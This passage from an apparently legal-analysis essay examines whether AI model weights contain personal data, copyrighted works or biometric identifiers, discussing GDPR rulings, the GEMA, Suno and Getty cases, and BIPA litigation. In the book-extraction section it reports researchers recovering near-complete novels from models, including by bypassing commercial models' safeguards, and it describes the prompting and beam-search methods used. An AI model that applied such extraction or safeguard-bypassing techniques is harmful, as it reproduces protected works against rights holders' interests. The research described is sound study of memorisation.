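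If a developer trains a model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before deployment, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training does not make its operation unlawful. The authority can still act against the developer for the training. Hamburg would treat every language model this way, whereas the Board would do so only for models that have passed the anonymity test. A developer with doubtful training data therefore has a strong incentive to claim that its model is anonymous, which gives authorities good reason to examine the claim closely.

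### Personal for one holder and not for another

The Board's opinion left open how far a company's duties depend on what other people could do with the same data. The CJEU addressed this question on 4 September 2025 in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (EDPS v SRB), a case about bank shareholders.

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, decided to write down the capital of Banco Popular Español and transfer its shares to a buyer. It later invited the affected shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It gave each comment a random 33-digit code and sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could match the codes to names. Such data are pseudonymised, meaning nobody can attribute them to a person without additional information held elsewhere. Some commenters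 complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

The CJEU held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. The comments in the case remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key to identify the commenters. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the safeguards nor identify the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. The case arose under the regulation for EU institutions, but the court interprets that regulation's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's. *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a note in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, calls this the "relative" approach to personal data.

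The ruling limits how far a company can benefit from this. If a holder passes data to someone who can identify the people concerned, the data are personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the holder. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the SRB's duty to inform people depended on its own position when it collected the comments, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

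The judgment's reasoning can extend to AI models, although the case did not concern them. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, trains a model on the records and licenses it to a drug company. The model sometimes reproduces a record with its code. The hospital can look up the patient, so the model contains personal data from the hospital's perspective. The drug company has no list of codes, so the same weights may be anonymous from its perspective, unless a detail such as a rare illness or a small village identifies the patient. If the company publishes the weights and a neighbour could recognise the patient, the GDPR applies to the publication.

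A deployer of an ordinary chatbot gains less. Deloitte received comments without names, but a model that completes "Mia Müller lives at" with her address supplies the name and address together, so the deployer needs no separate key to identify her. The form of access still matters, because a company that has downloaded the weights can analyse them as well as query the model, while one that connects over the internet can only send queries.

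The law firm VISCHER proposed a similar approach a year before the ruling. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) argues that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who has access to the outputs. The ruling, EDPS v SRB, lends this some support and may narrow the EDPB's test. Under that test, authorities consider what the controller "or another person" could do. The EDPB intervened in the case to argue that pseudonymised data should be treated as personal for everyone, and the court rejected that position. It read "another person" as covering only people who have, or may have, access to the means of identification. A deployer can now argue that a developer's private knowledge does not make the model personal data for the deployer. The argument is weak for openly published weights, because anyone might obtain them, including people with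 the skill to extract data.

### Sensitive data left over in models

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions and some other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. In 2023 the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them when it collects them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. A large web scrape will almost certainly include a sensitive item.

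In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception for AI as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to a presidency paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, the exception covers only developers who end up with sensitive data without aiming to process it. They would first have to take measures to avoid collecting it. Under the proposed text, reproduced by the European dentists' association CED (2026), a developer who identifies sensitive data in its datasets "or in the AI system or AI model" would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to prevent the data from being used to produce outputs and protect it from disclosure and any other access by third parties (Michael and Kostekoglou, 2026).

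The duty to remove data from a model is worded as a content duty, and the fallback is close to an output duty. Suppose a developer discovers that its model completes "Mia Müller suffers from" with her real illness, which it learned from a local news article. Deleting the article from the dataset is easy, but that protects only the next model. Removing a memorised fact from the current model usually means changing its weights, and the Commission's explanatory text, quoted by Pinsent Masons, gives the need for "re-engineering" a model as the main example of disproportionate effort. Most developers would therefore probably argue for the fallback and install a filter.

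The fallback would best suit a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because it can filter every answer. Publishing the weights gives third parties the memorised data without the filter, and it is hard to see how a company could then protect the data from them. The duty also begins only when a developer identifies sensitive data, which could reward developers for not looking. The Commission's text limits this incentive by requiring appropriate measures throughout the model's life.

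A filter would also have to distinguish between people. The law firm Linklaters wonders whether the chatbot Grok could still state that Joe Biden is a Democrat, since party membership reveals a political opinion. The GDPR has an exception for information that people have manifestly made public themselves, which probably covers a president's party but would not cover a private citizen's leaked membership.

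None of this was law by early December 2026. The Commission had also proposed to rewrite the definition of personal data. When a company passes on information that it cannot link to anyone but the recipient can, the Commission's explanatory text would treat the information as personal only for the recipient. The CJEU had held that it also becomes personal, indirectly, for the company. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from February, kept the passage on removing and shielding sensitive data but dropped the new definition. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed that change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

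The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, and it leaves the definition of personal data unchanged, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes a new Article 25a that largely follows EDPS v SRB. Under this article, pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party who cannot identify the people concerned, but passing the data to someone who can identify them counts as processing personal data. The position keeps the duty to delete sensitive data. According to Cornelißen, the fallback applies when deletion is technically impossible, a stricter condition than the disproportionate effort in the earlier texts.

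Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. The privacy group noyb complained in *AI* (2026) that it creates "massive loopholes for AI". Ströbele Romero reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) that the European Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October. Cornelißen expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027. Parliament then has to negotiate a common text with the Council and the Commission. Until the new exception takes effect, a developer who finds Mia's illness in a model has to rely on the existing exceptions in Article 9.

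## Copyright: whether song lyrics and photographs are copies inside the weights

Copyright courts have to decide whether a model's weights contain songs, books and photographs, a similar question to the one Europe's privacy authorities face about addresses. Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy a work. If the weights contain a copy, a developer may infringe that right by storing or distributing the model, even if no user ever asks for the work. In November 2025 two European courts reached opposite results a week apart. The High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion stored none of its training photographs. A court in Munich then found that two OpenAI models contained the lyrics of nine German songs.

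### Nine songs and a few plain questions

GEMA, a German society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over song lyrics, including those of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerns GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained both models on the lyrics.

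GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for each song's lyrics by title, and then for the chorus or a verse. For some queries they set up a customised version whose instructions described it as an expert who knew all song lyrics. The chatbot did not search the web, so the words could not have come from a live page. Its versions differed from the originals in places, but the court compared the two and ruled out coincidence because the songs were too long and complex.

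The court accepted this comparison as proof that the models had memorised the lyrics. The questions contained only a title, so the rest of the words had to come from the weights. GEMA did not have to identify a separate block of data for each song. The court reasoned that a work broken up into parameters during training is still physically fixed in the model, and that it counts as a copy if someone can make it perceptible, even indirectly.

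OpenAI argued that its parameters reflect patterns from the whole training set and hold no particular text. The court replied that "it can remain open how memorization works in detail", according to the translation in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). It required proof that the lyrics were reproducibly contained in the model, but not proof of where they were stored.

Because of this finding, OpenAI also lost its main defence. EU law allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis that looks for patterns) unless the rights holder has opted out. The court accepted that this exception can cover copies made while assembling a training dataset, but not lyrics that stay in the finished model, because keeping a whole text goes beyond analysing it. OpenAI also argued that users were responsible for whatever their prompts produced. The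 court rejected this argument for simple prompts but left open whether a user who provokes an output may be responsible for it.

The order forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in its models or in the chatbot's answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. An appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), and no decision appears to have followed.

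### Suno and the 176 prompts

On 31 July 2026 the same chamber ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company that runs an AI music generator. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* describes the 143-page judgment. GEMA's employees and lawyers entered the original lyrics of six songs, with a title and a musical style but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. They needed 176 identical prompts to get the disputed version of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 for "Big in Japan". The other songs took between 4 and 14.

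The court again inferred memorisation from the outputs. It reasoned that the weights always give the same result for the same input, and that the randomness comes from a later selection step. A song could therefore be fixed in the model as a set of probabilities, much as an MP3 file fixes a song after discarding some detail.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence against OpenAI. GEMA supplied the lyrics itself, so only the music could show what the weights held. The number of attempts also matters. If a generator that had never encountered "Atemlos" had a 1 per cent chance per attempt of producing a tune that listeners found recognisably similar, the chance of at least one such tune would be 4 per cent after four attempts and 83 per cent after 176. The true rate of accidental resemblance may be far below 1 per cent, but somebody would have to measure it, for example by running the same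 test on comparable songs that Suno had not used in training. PPC Land's account mentions no such comparison.

Suno asked for expert evidence on the musical comparison, but the judges refused because they counted themselves among both average listeners and listeners reasonably familiar with music. They compared the bass figures, upbeats and intervals themselves and found that the differences did not break the audible connection to the originals. This is a reasonable way to decide whether two songs sound alike, but it cannot answer the statistical question of how often a model would produce such a likeness without having memorised the song.

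GEMA lost one of its claims because of the 176 prompts. German law gives authors a right over making a work available so that people can access it when they choose. The Munich court held that a song that may take 176 attempts to extract is not available in that sense, though it found that Suno had infringed a broader right of communication to the public. The court still found that the model contained a copy, despite the difficulty of extracting it.

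The judgment may also affect how developers train models. The court wrote that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the text and data mining exception does not cover training on protected works, but added that not all models memorise their training data. On the court's view, whether training was lawful would depend on what the weights contained afterwards. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* summarises the ruling more narrowly, as covering models that reproduce the works in response to relatively simple prompts. The judgment was not yet final in August 2026.

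### Getty Images and the missing copy

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, in London. The copying during training took place outside the UK, so the copyright claim that reached judgment concerned the finished model. UK law prohibits importing an "infringing copy" of a work. According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty did not claim that the model stored its photographs. It argued that the weights were an infringing copy anyway, because making them would have infringed copyright.

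In *Getty Images v Stability AI* ([2025] EWHC 2863 (Ch)), the judge, Joanna Smith, held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy. Taylor Wessing quotes the central step in her reasoning: "An infringing copy must be a copy." Smith relied on an earlier case, *Sony v Ball*, in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. She accepted that any kind of electronic storage could be an infringing copy, but found that the weights had never contained a copy.

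The evidence included the sizes of the training dataset, about 220 terabytes, and the weights, 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of roughly 64,000 to 1. The weights therefore cannot hold all the images, but they could still hold a particular one, since 3.44 gigabytes is enough for some 34,000 photographs of 100 kilobytes each if the model used the space for nothing else. Smith accepted that memorisation can happen, for instance with watermarks that appear many times in the data. But there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of the works in the case.

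The two courts therefore disagree less than their results suggest. Both asked whether the weights contained a work. GEMA had outputs that matched its songs, while Getty neither alleged nor proved that the model had memorised a photograph. Smith's ruling is good authority that weights containing no copy of a work are not themselves a copy, but it gives little reason to think that weights can never contain one.

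IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that in December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. The Court of Appeal does not appear to have published a ruling by early December 2026. If Getty wins, weights could be an infringing copy because of how the developer made them, even if they contain no photograph. A claimant would then need records of the training, but not evidence about the model's contents. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that such a win would be limited because only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brings the weights into the UK, while the web version runs on servers abroad. Stability AI could presumably avoid liability by offering only the web version.

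The CJEU may not settle the matter soon either. In *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a Hungarian court asked it about Google's Gemini chatbot and the training of language models. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges mentioned this pending case in the OpenAI ruling. Advocate General Szpunar, whose role is to give the court an independent opinion before it decides, considers the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 3 November 2026).

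Szpunar discusses those questions anyway and concludes that using works to train a language model "involves acts of reproduction". The opinion includes "the trained model in itself" under that conclusion, alongside the stages before and during training. The conclusion alone does not mean that finished weights are a copy, since copying works into a training dataset would be enough to make it true. Szpunar also warns that some of the opinion's views on hypothetical matters are provisional. If the court follows the advice to concentrate on the other questions, it will decide the case without ruling on weights.

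### How likely a model is to repeat a text

A model may produce a work on one attempt and not on the next. The Suno case therefore raises the question of how often a model must produce a work before its weights count as containing a copy. The court in the OpenAI case could avoid this question. For text, anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate how often it will produce a work.

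To find the probability that a language model will continue a prompt with one exact passage, multiply the probabilities it gives to the passage's tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each probability assumes that the model has already produced the earlier tokens correctly. The chance of getting the passage at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a passage of 50 tokens, or about 38 words, this gives:

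| Probability of each token | Probability of the whole passage | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.36 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 580 |
| 0.87 | 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.0000000000000009 | about 3 quadrillion |

Small differences in the probability of each token become large differences in the probability of a whole passage, and longer passages are less likely to be reproduced in full. If each token has a probability of 0.98, a complete lyric of 300 tokens has a probability of only 0.002, and a user would need about 1,300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of getting it in one piece. But someone who could recognise the right words could collect it in six pieces of 50 tokens, with an average of about three attempts per piece.

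The figures also assume that the software picks each token at random according to its probability. Software can instead always pick the most probable token. A token with a probability of 0.90 must be the most probable one, so the passage in the second row would then appear on every attempt. According to the Munich judgment, advanced users of OpenAI's programming interface can choose this setting. Reproducing the passage from the same weights can therefore take 580 attempts or one, depending on a setting that is not part of the weights.

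Researchers still need a cut-off for deciding whether a model has memorised a passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, chose a probability of 0.1 per cent for 50 tokens. To check that this excludes coincidence, they tested Meta's Llama models on books published after the models' training data ended. In one such novel, every passage had a probability below a trillionth of the cut-off, except the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

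One success in a thousand attempts is therefore very good evidence of memorisation, but it does not establish that the model "contains a copy" in the legal sense. No particular success rate marks where a copy begins. A court or legislature that wanted a numerical threshold would have to specify the length of the passage, the prompt, the software settings and the number of attempts, because changing any of them can change whether a model meets the threshold.

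### What the book experiments found

Cooper and colleagues applied their measure to 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used for training. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At every step they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They worked out how much of the book was in passages whose probability exceeded a chosen threshold.

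The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* show how much the answer depends on the model, the book and the threshold. All three models were trained on both books.

| Model | Book | Share of book at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
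| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised on average only about 0.6 per cent of passages sampled from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. A developer therefore cannot use a low average rate as a defence against the copyright owner of a particular book.

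The researchers could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts.

Extracting 50 tokens at a time requires the tester to have the book already. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to recover *Harry Potter* from its opening alone. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, a method that keeps several candidate continuations and follows the most probable. They then used the model's output as the prompt for the next stretch. The only other help they gave was the next chapter heading, which they inserted when the model would have stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Beam search involves no randomness, so repeating the procedure produces the same text.

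Companies that keep their weights private add safeguards against this. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and repeatedly asked for more. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter*, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

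Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each of the four models and reported the best single run, so these numbers cannot be used to rank the models. They also chose mainly books that Llama was known to have memorised, and most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent or less. But the results show that at least some commercial models can reproduce long protected works.

The differences between books help to explain *Kadrey v. Meta*, an American ruling from June 2025. According to Taylor Wessing, an expert in the case could not get any Llama model to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. The court did not consider whether the weights were copies, and it held that the training was fair use, an American defence that permits some unlicensed copying. The table suggests that Kadrey was poorly placed to argue memorisation, but Llama 3.1 70B had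 memorised much of another plaintiff's book, Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are poorly suited to such claims, because each combination of book and model needs its own test.

### Whether the prompt supplies the work

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that if a model can produce a long memorised text, the text must be encoded in its parameters. They write, "There is nowhere else it could be." On this view, extraction reveals a copy that was already in the model.

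Some critics reply that what a model reproduces depends heavily on the prompt. According to Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Adi Haviv and colleagues stress that nobody can read a text directly from the weights and that extraction depends on prompts and prior knowledge. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, which may carry information about what a person saw but yields a recognisable image only after a separate system has inferred one. Aline Larroyed similarly objects to treating a model as a store of files.

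Lemley and Cooper answer that the comparison with brain scans fails because the model under test generates the text itself, without a separate system to reconstruct it. The control experiments support them. When Cooper and colleagues gave the same kind of prompts to Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, it could reproduce only some famous quotations from Coates's book, which had probably appeared elsewhere in its training data. If the prompts had supplied the text, Phi 4 should have been able to reproduce the rest too.

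The critics' point applies to some tests. GEMA's prompts to Suno contained the full lyrics, so getting those lyrics back was no evidence of memorisation. A very detailed description of a photograph might also make an image generator produce something similar without memorisation. A fair test discounts what the prompt supplied and checks whether a model that never trained on the work could have produced the rest. GEMA's questions to ChatGPT meet this standard easily, because a song's title does not determine its lyrics.

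That settles where the information comes from, but not whether it is legally a copy. Matthew Sag, another copyright scholar, accepts that some memorisation matters to copyright law but rejects comparisons between models and compressed files such as MP3s. The Munich court relied on such a comparison in the Suno case. An MP3 file sounds the same every time it is played, whereas a chatbot may answer the same question differently.

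### A test based on ease of extraction

American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will adopt a functional test, under which a model contains a copy only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. The US Copyright Act requires a work to be fixed in an object for "more than transitory duration". Lemley and Cooper sort works by how well they meet this requirement.

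Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, because a short prompt reliably produces the whole book. *Sandman Slim* is probably not in the model, since even thousands of attempts produce no significant part of it. Other works fall in between, appearing only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find no copy of these works in the model. They reason that if the one successful output in a thousand were stored there, the other 999 outputs would be too, and the model would have to hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They compare the weights in such cases to ingredients that have not yet been made into a meal.

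The argument about the other 999 outputs is weaker than it looks, as Lemley and Cooper partly concede. The memorised passage may have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each of the others 1 in 100 million, which makes the passage 100,000 times more likely than any of them. Only training on the work explains that difference. Deterministic methods such as beam search can often recover such a passage on the first attempt.

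A functional test would therefore need to specify whose effort to extract a work counts. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run beam search, while a chatbot's subscriber has to get past the company's safeguards. The lyrics GEMA obtained from ChatGPT would almost certainly count as copies, since a plain question was enough to produce them. The version of "Atemlos" that took Suno's users 176 prompts is a doubtful case. Without random selection, the model would give the same output every time, but that output might not be the song.

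Developers who publish their weights have the most to lose, because if the weights contain a copy of a book, every download makes another. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work, and courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. Even if a court finds that the model contains a copy, it might still hold that the copy is fair use, or that it is too trivial to matter because users cannot practically retrieve it.

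As a matter of policy, Lemley and Cooper would prefer a law that covers only copies that reach people, which would replace the content duty with an output duty. They doubt that this is current law, because American courts already treat unused and unseen copies as infringing. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the lawsuits involved, including *Kadrey v. Meta*, though the test he and Cooper predict could expose such companies to large claims.

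The functional test has another drawback for developers. Lemley and Cooper accept that its result can change as researchers find better ways to extract text, even though the weights stay the same. Longer prompts have already raised the recoverable share of *Beloved* from an eighth to nearly four fifths. A company that tests a model carefully before publishing it could find years later that it has been distributing copies of a novel, and it can't recall the models people have already downloaded.

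## Biometric law: duties attached to face and voice embeddings

Biometric law mostly concerns the list of numbers that a recognition system computes from one person's face or voice and often stores under that person's name. A company can locate this list, whereas a copyright court has to infer that a model contains a copy from what it produces, because nobody can locate *Harry Potter* among the weights. Illinois has regulated scans of faces and "voiceprints" since 2008. In 2021 a US federal regulator went further and explicitly ordered a company to destroy "face embeddings". The court cases depend on whether such a list measures a face and whether it can identify anybody.

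### How a photograph becomes an embedding

The toy face-matching model described earlier received two ready-made measurements, the distance between the eyes and the length of the nose. A real face recogniser starts from the pixels of a photograph, and no engineer chooses what it measures. Its developers train it on many photographs, labelled to show which ones are of the same person.

One influential method comes from FaceNet, a system that three Google researchers described in 2015. Each training example consists of two photographs of one person and one of somebody else. The network turns all three into embeddings, and the training software computes

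loss = max(0, d(Ana₁, Ana₂) − d(Ana₁, Ben) + m),

where d is the squared distance between two embeddings and m is a safety margin, here 0.2. Suppose a barely trained network puts Ana's two photographs 0.9 apart and puts Ana and Ben only 0.7 apart. The loss is 0.9 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.4. The software then changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss, which pulls Ana's photographs together and pushes Ben's away. Once the distances reach 0.3 and 1.2, the loss is zero and this trio causes no further change. After enough examples, the network can also tell apart people who were never in the training data.

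To compare two photographs, the software checks whether their embeddings are similar enough to pass a threshold. A strict threshold misses some true matches, while a loose one lets in more false ones. Suppose a company chooses a threshold with a false match rate of one in a million, so that photographs of two different people match once in a million comparisons:

| Task | Faces compared with the new photograph | Expected false matches |
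|---|---|---|
| Unlock one phone | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Suggest a name from 500 friends | 500 | 0.0005 |
| Search a national database | 10,000,000 | 10 |

If Ana is in the national database and the search finds her, it returns about eleven people, ten of whom are not Ana. Her embedding is the same in every row, but whether it identifies her depends on the threshold, the size of the database, and whether someone has attached her name to a record in it.

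### What the statutes cover

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) protects "biometric identifiers", which it defines as retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans "of hand or face geometry". The definition excludes photographs. A company must give written notice and obtain written consent before it collects an identifier. It must also publish a schedule for destroying identifiers no later than three years after the person's last contact with the company.

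People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025) reports that, in a case about Amazon's Alexa assistant, a federal judge certified a class of people whose voiceprints Amazon had created, after Amazon put the number of users at about 1.18 million. At one violation each, damages would total between $1.2 billion and $5.9 billion. In 2024, Illinois limited damages for repeated violations against the same person, and in April 2026 a federal appeals court applied that limit to older cases too, according to DLA Piper.

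The GDPR's definition is less tied to any one technology. Biometric data are personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. "Allow" fits searching a database for a matching face, and "confirm" fits a phone checking a face against its owner's. Geometry isn't part of the definition, so a face recogniser's embedding fits it fairly easily. "Unique" can hardly mean infallible, because every recogniser has a false match rate and the definition would then cover none of their embeddings.

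This definition depends on what the data make possible. The GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data also depends on purpose, because it covers biometric data only when someone processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person. A company that computes face embeddings only to count repeat visitors would probably have to argue about whether recognising an unnamed visitor counts as unique identification.

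### Geometry without named distances

Illinois legislators put the phrase "scan of face geometry" in the state's biometric privacy statute in 2008, when they may have pictured software that measured the distance between the eyes. The numbers in a modern face embedding need not correspond to distances like that. If the phrase requires named measurements, most current face recognition falls outside the statute.

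In an early ruling, *Rivera v. Google Inc* (2017), Judge Edmond Chang of the federal court in Chicago read the phrase broadly. Two people had sued over face templates that Google Photos made from photographs. Google argued that the exclusion of photographs also covered templates derived from them. Chang disagreed and let the case continue. Chang wrote that an identifier is "a set of measurements of a specified physical component" used to identify a person, not the underlying medium or a way of taking measurements (quoted in Biometric Update's *Google requests appeal of decision in biometric privacy lawsuit*).

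BIPA also protects "biometric information", meaning information based on an identifier and used to identify someone, however a company converts or stores it. Chang saw this category as a way to stop companies from escaping the law by changing an identifier's format (Proskauer, *Court Refuses to Dismiss Biometric Privacy Action over Facial Recognition Technology*, 2017). But the category leaves out information derived from excluded items, such as photographs, so a claimant challenging an embedding made from a photograph has to rely mainly on the words "scan of face geometry". *Rivera* never settled what those words mean for a neural network. Google won in December 2018 because the court found that its face-grouping feature had caused no concrete injury (Perkins Coie, *Google Defeats Biometric Privacy Lawsuit on Article III Standing Grounds*).

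The same question is now heading for trial in *Doe v. Apple*, a case about Apple's Photos app, which sorts pictures by the people in them. The software computes a "faceprint" of 128 numbers for a face. On 30 September 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel of the federal court for southern Illinois held that whether these faceprints are scans of face geometry is a disputed question of fact. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the order, Apple's detection network finds faces and facial landmarks but "does not map the coordinates of the face". Rosenstengel ruled for Apple only on "face crops", the cut-out pictures of faces, which fits the statute's exclusion of photographs.

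Experts could test this in two ways. One is to train a probe to predict the distance between a person's eyes from the faceprint. Success would show that the faceprint contains geometric information even though no single number in it is a distance. This would be limited evidence, because a photograph contains the same information and the statute excludes photographs. A more informative test would be to change a face's proportions in an image, keep the skin, hair and lighting the same, and measure how much the faceprint changes. A large change would show that the recogniser relies on the shape of the face. If the recogniser relied mainly on skin texture, Apple would have a real argument.

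Chang's reading still seems better, because a recogniser that compares faces by 128 learned numbers does what the legislature was worried about, and usually does it better than software that compares named distances. But "geometry" must exclude something, and neither *Rivera* nor the Apple order specifies what.

### Whether the numbers must be able to identify someone

The main appeal ruling on face embeddings is *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature found the faces in each photograph, standardised them, and computed a string of numbers called a "face signature" for each one. It then compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's Facebook friends who had turned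 on face recognition. It deleted the signature within a fraction of a second, whether or not it found a match.

A lower court had ruled for Facebook because obtaining consent from strangers would be impossible. The Ninth Circuit rejected this reasoning because BIPA protects any "person", including people who have no relationship with the company. But it still ruled for Facebook, holding that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone, so the statute does not cover a scan of face geometry that cannot.

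The court drew this test partly from *Hazlitt v. Apple*, an earlier stage of the Photos case, in which an Illinois federal court had held that an identifier is data that "could be used to identify a person", even if the company never uses it that way. The Ninth Circuit accepted that standard but concluded that Facebook's signatures could not be used to identify a person. It relied mainly on a declaration by Gary McCoy, a Facebook product manager, that nobody could reverse-engineer a signature and that non-users were anonymous to Facebook. Zellmer argued that signatures could predict age and gender. The court replied that knowing a person's gender still leaves about half the population as possible matches, and that Facebook had once matched Zellmer to a woman.

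A face recogniser identifies people by comparing one embedding with others, not by turning an embedding back into a face, so McCoy's point about reverse engineering doesn't settle whether a signature can identify someone. Facebook could not name Zellmer because it had no template of him to compare with. If he had opened an account and turned on face recognition, the same software could have computed the same numbers from the same photograph and suggested his name. The ruling is therefore about what Facebook's database contained, although the opinion presents it as a fact about the signature.

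"Could identify" may mean that anyone with a labelled photograph of Zellmer and the same recogniser could use the embedding to identify him, which is almost certainly true of a good embedding. Or it may mean that this company could identify him with what it had. The second meaning resembles the CJEU's approach to pseudonymised data, under which the same comments can be personal data for the agency that holds the key and anonymous for its consultant. This reading is awkward when a company keeps embeddings, because a shop could store thousands of strangers' embeddings outside the statute and then become subject to the consent duty for those same embeddings by buying a set of named photographs. The Ninth Circuit did not have to deal with this because Facebook deleted its signatures immediately.

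*Zellmer* does not bind courts in Illinois. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, notes that the Ninth Circuit is not usually considered the leading authority on an Illinois statute, and that other courts might distinguish the case. The Illinois rulings have mostly favoured claimants. In *Lewis v. Maverick Transportation*, Judge Rosenstengel held that a claimant need not allege that the company used the data for identification, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. In *Hartman v. Meta*, a 2024 case about face filters in Messenger, the same judge found it plausible that Meta could match scans to people because setting up an account links a name to a face (Nelson Mullins' *Meta's Bid to Dismiss Biometric Privacy Class Action Rejected*). Even in California, a federal trial court had refused to dismiss *Colombo v. YouTube*, a BIPA case about a tool for blurring faces.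 Morrison Foerster's *Getting BIPA Right* contrasts that decision with rulings that require a biometric identifier to identify a person.

Apple's case will test the point on stronger facts than Zellmer's. The complaint alleged that users can attach names to the faces in the app's People album, so a faceprint may have a named record to match. Rosenstengel left for trial the question of whether the faceprints can identify a person.

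### Who holds an embedding on a phone

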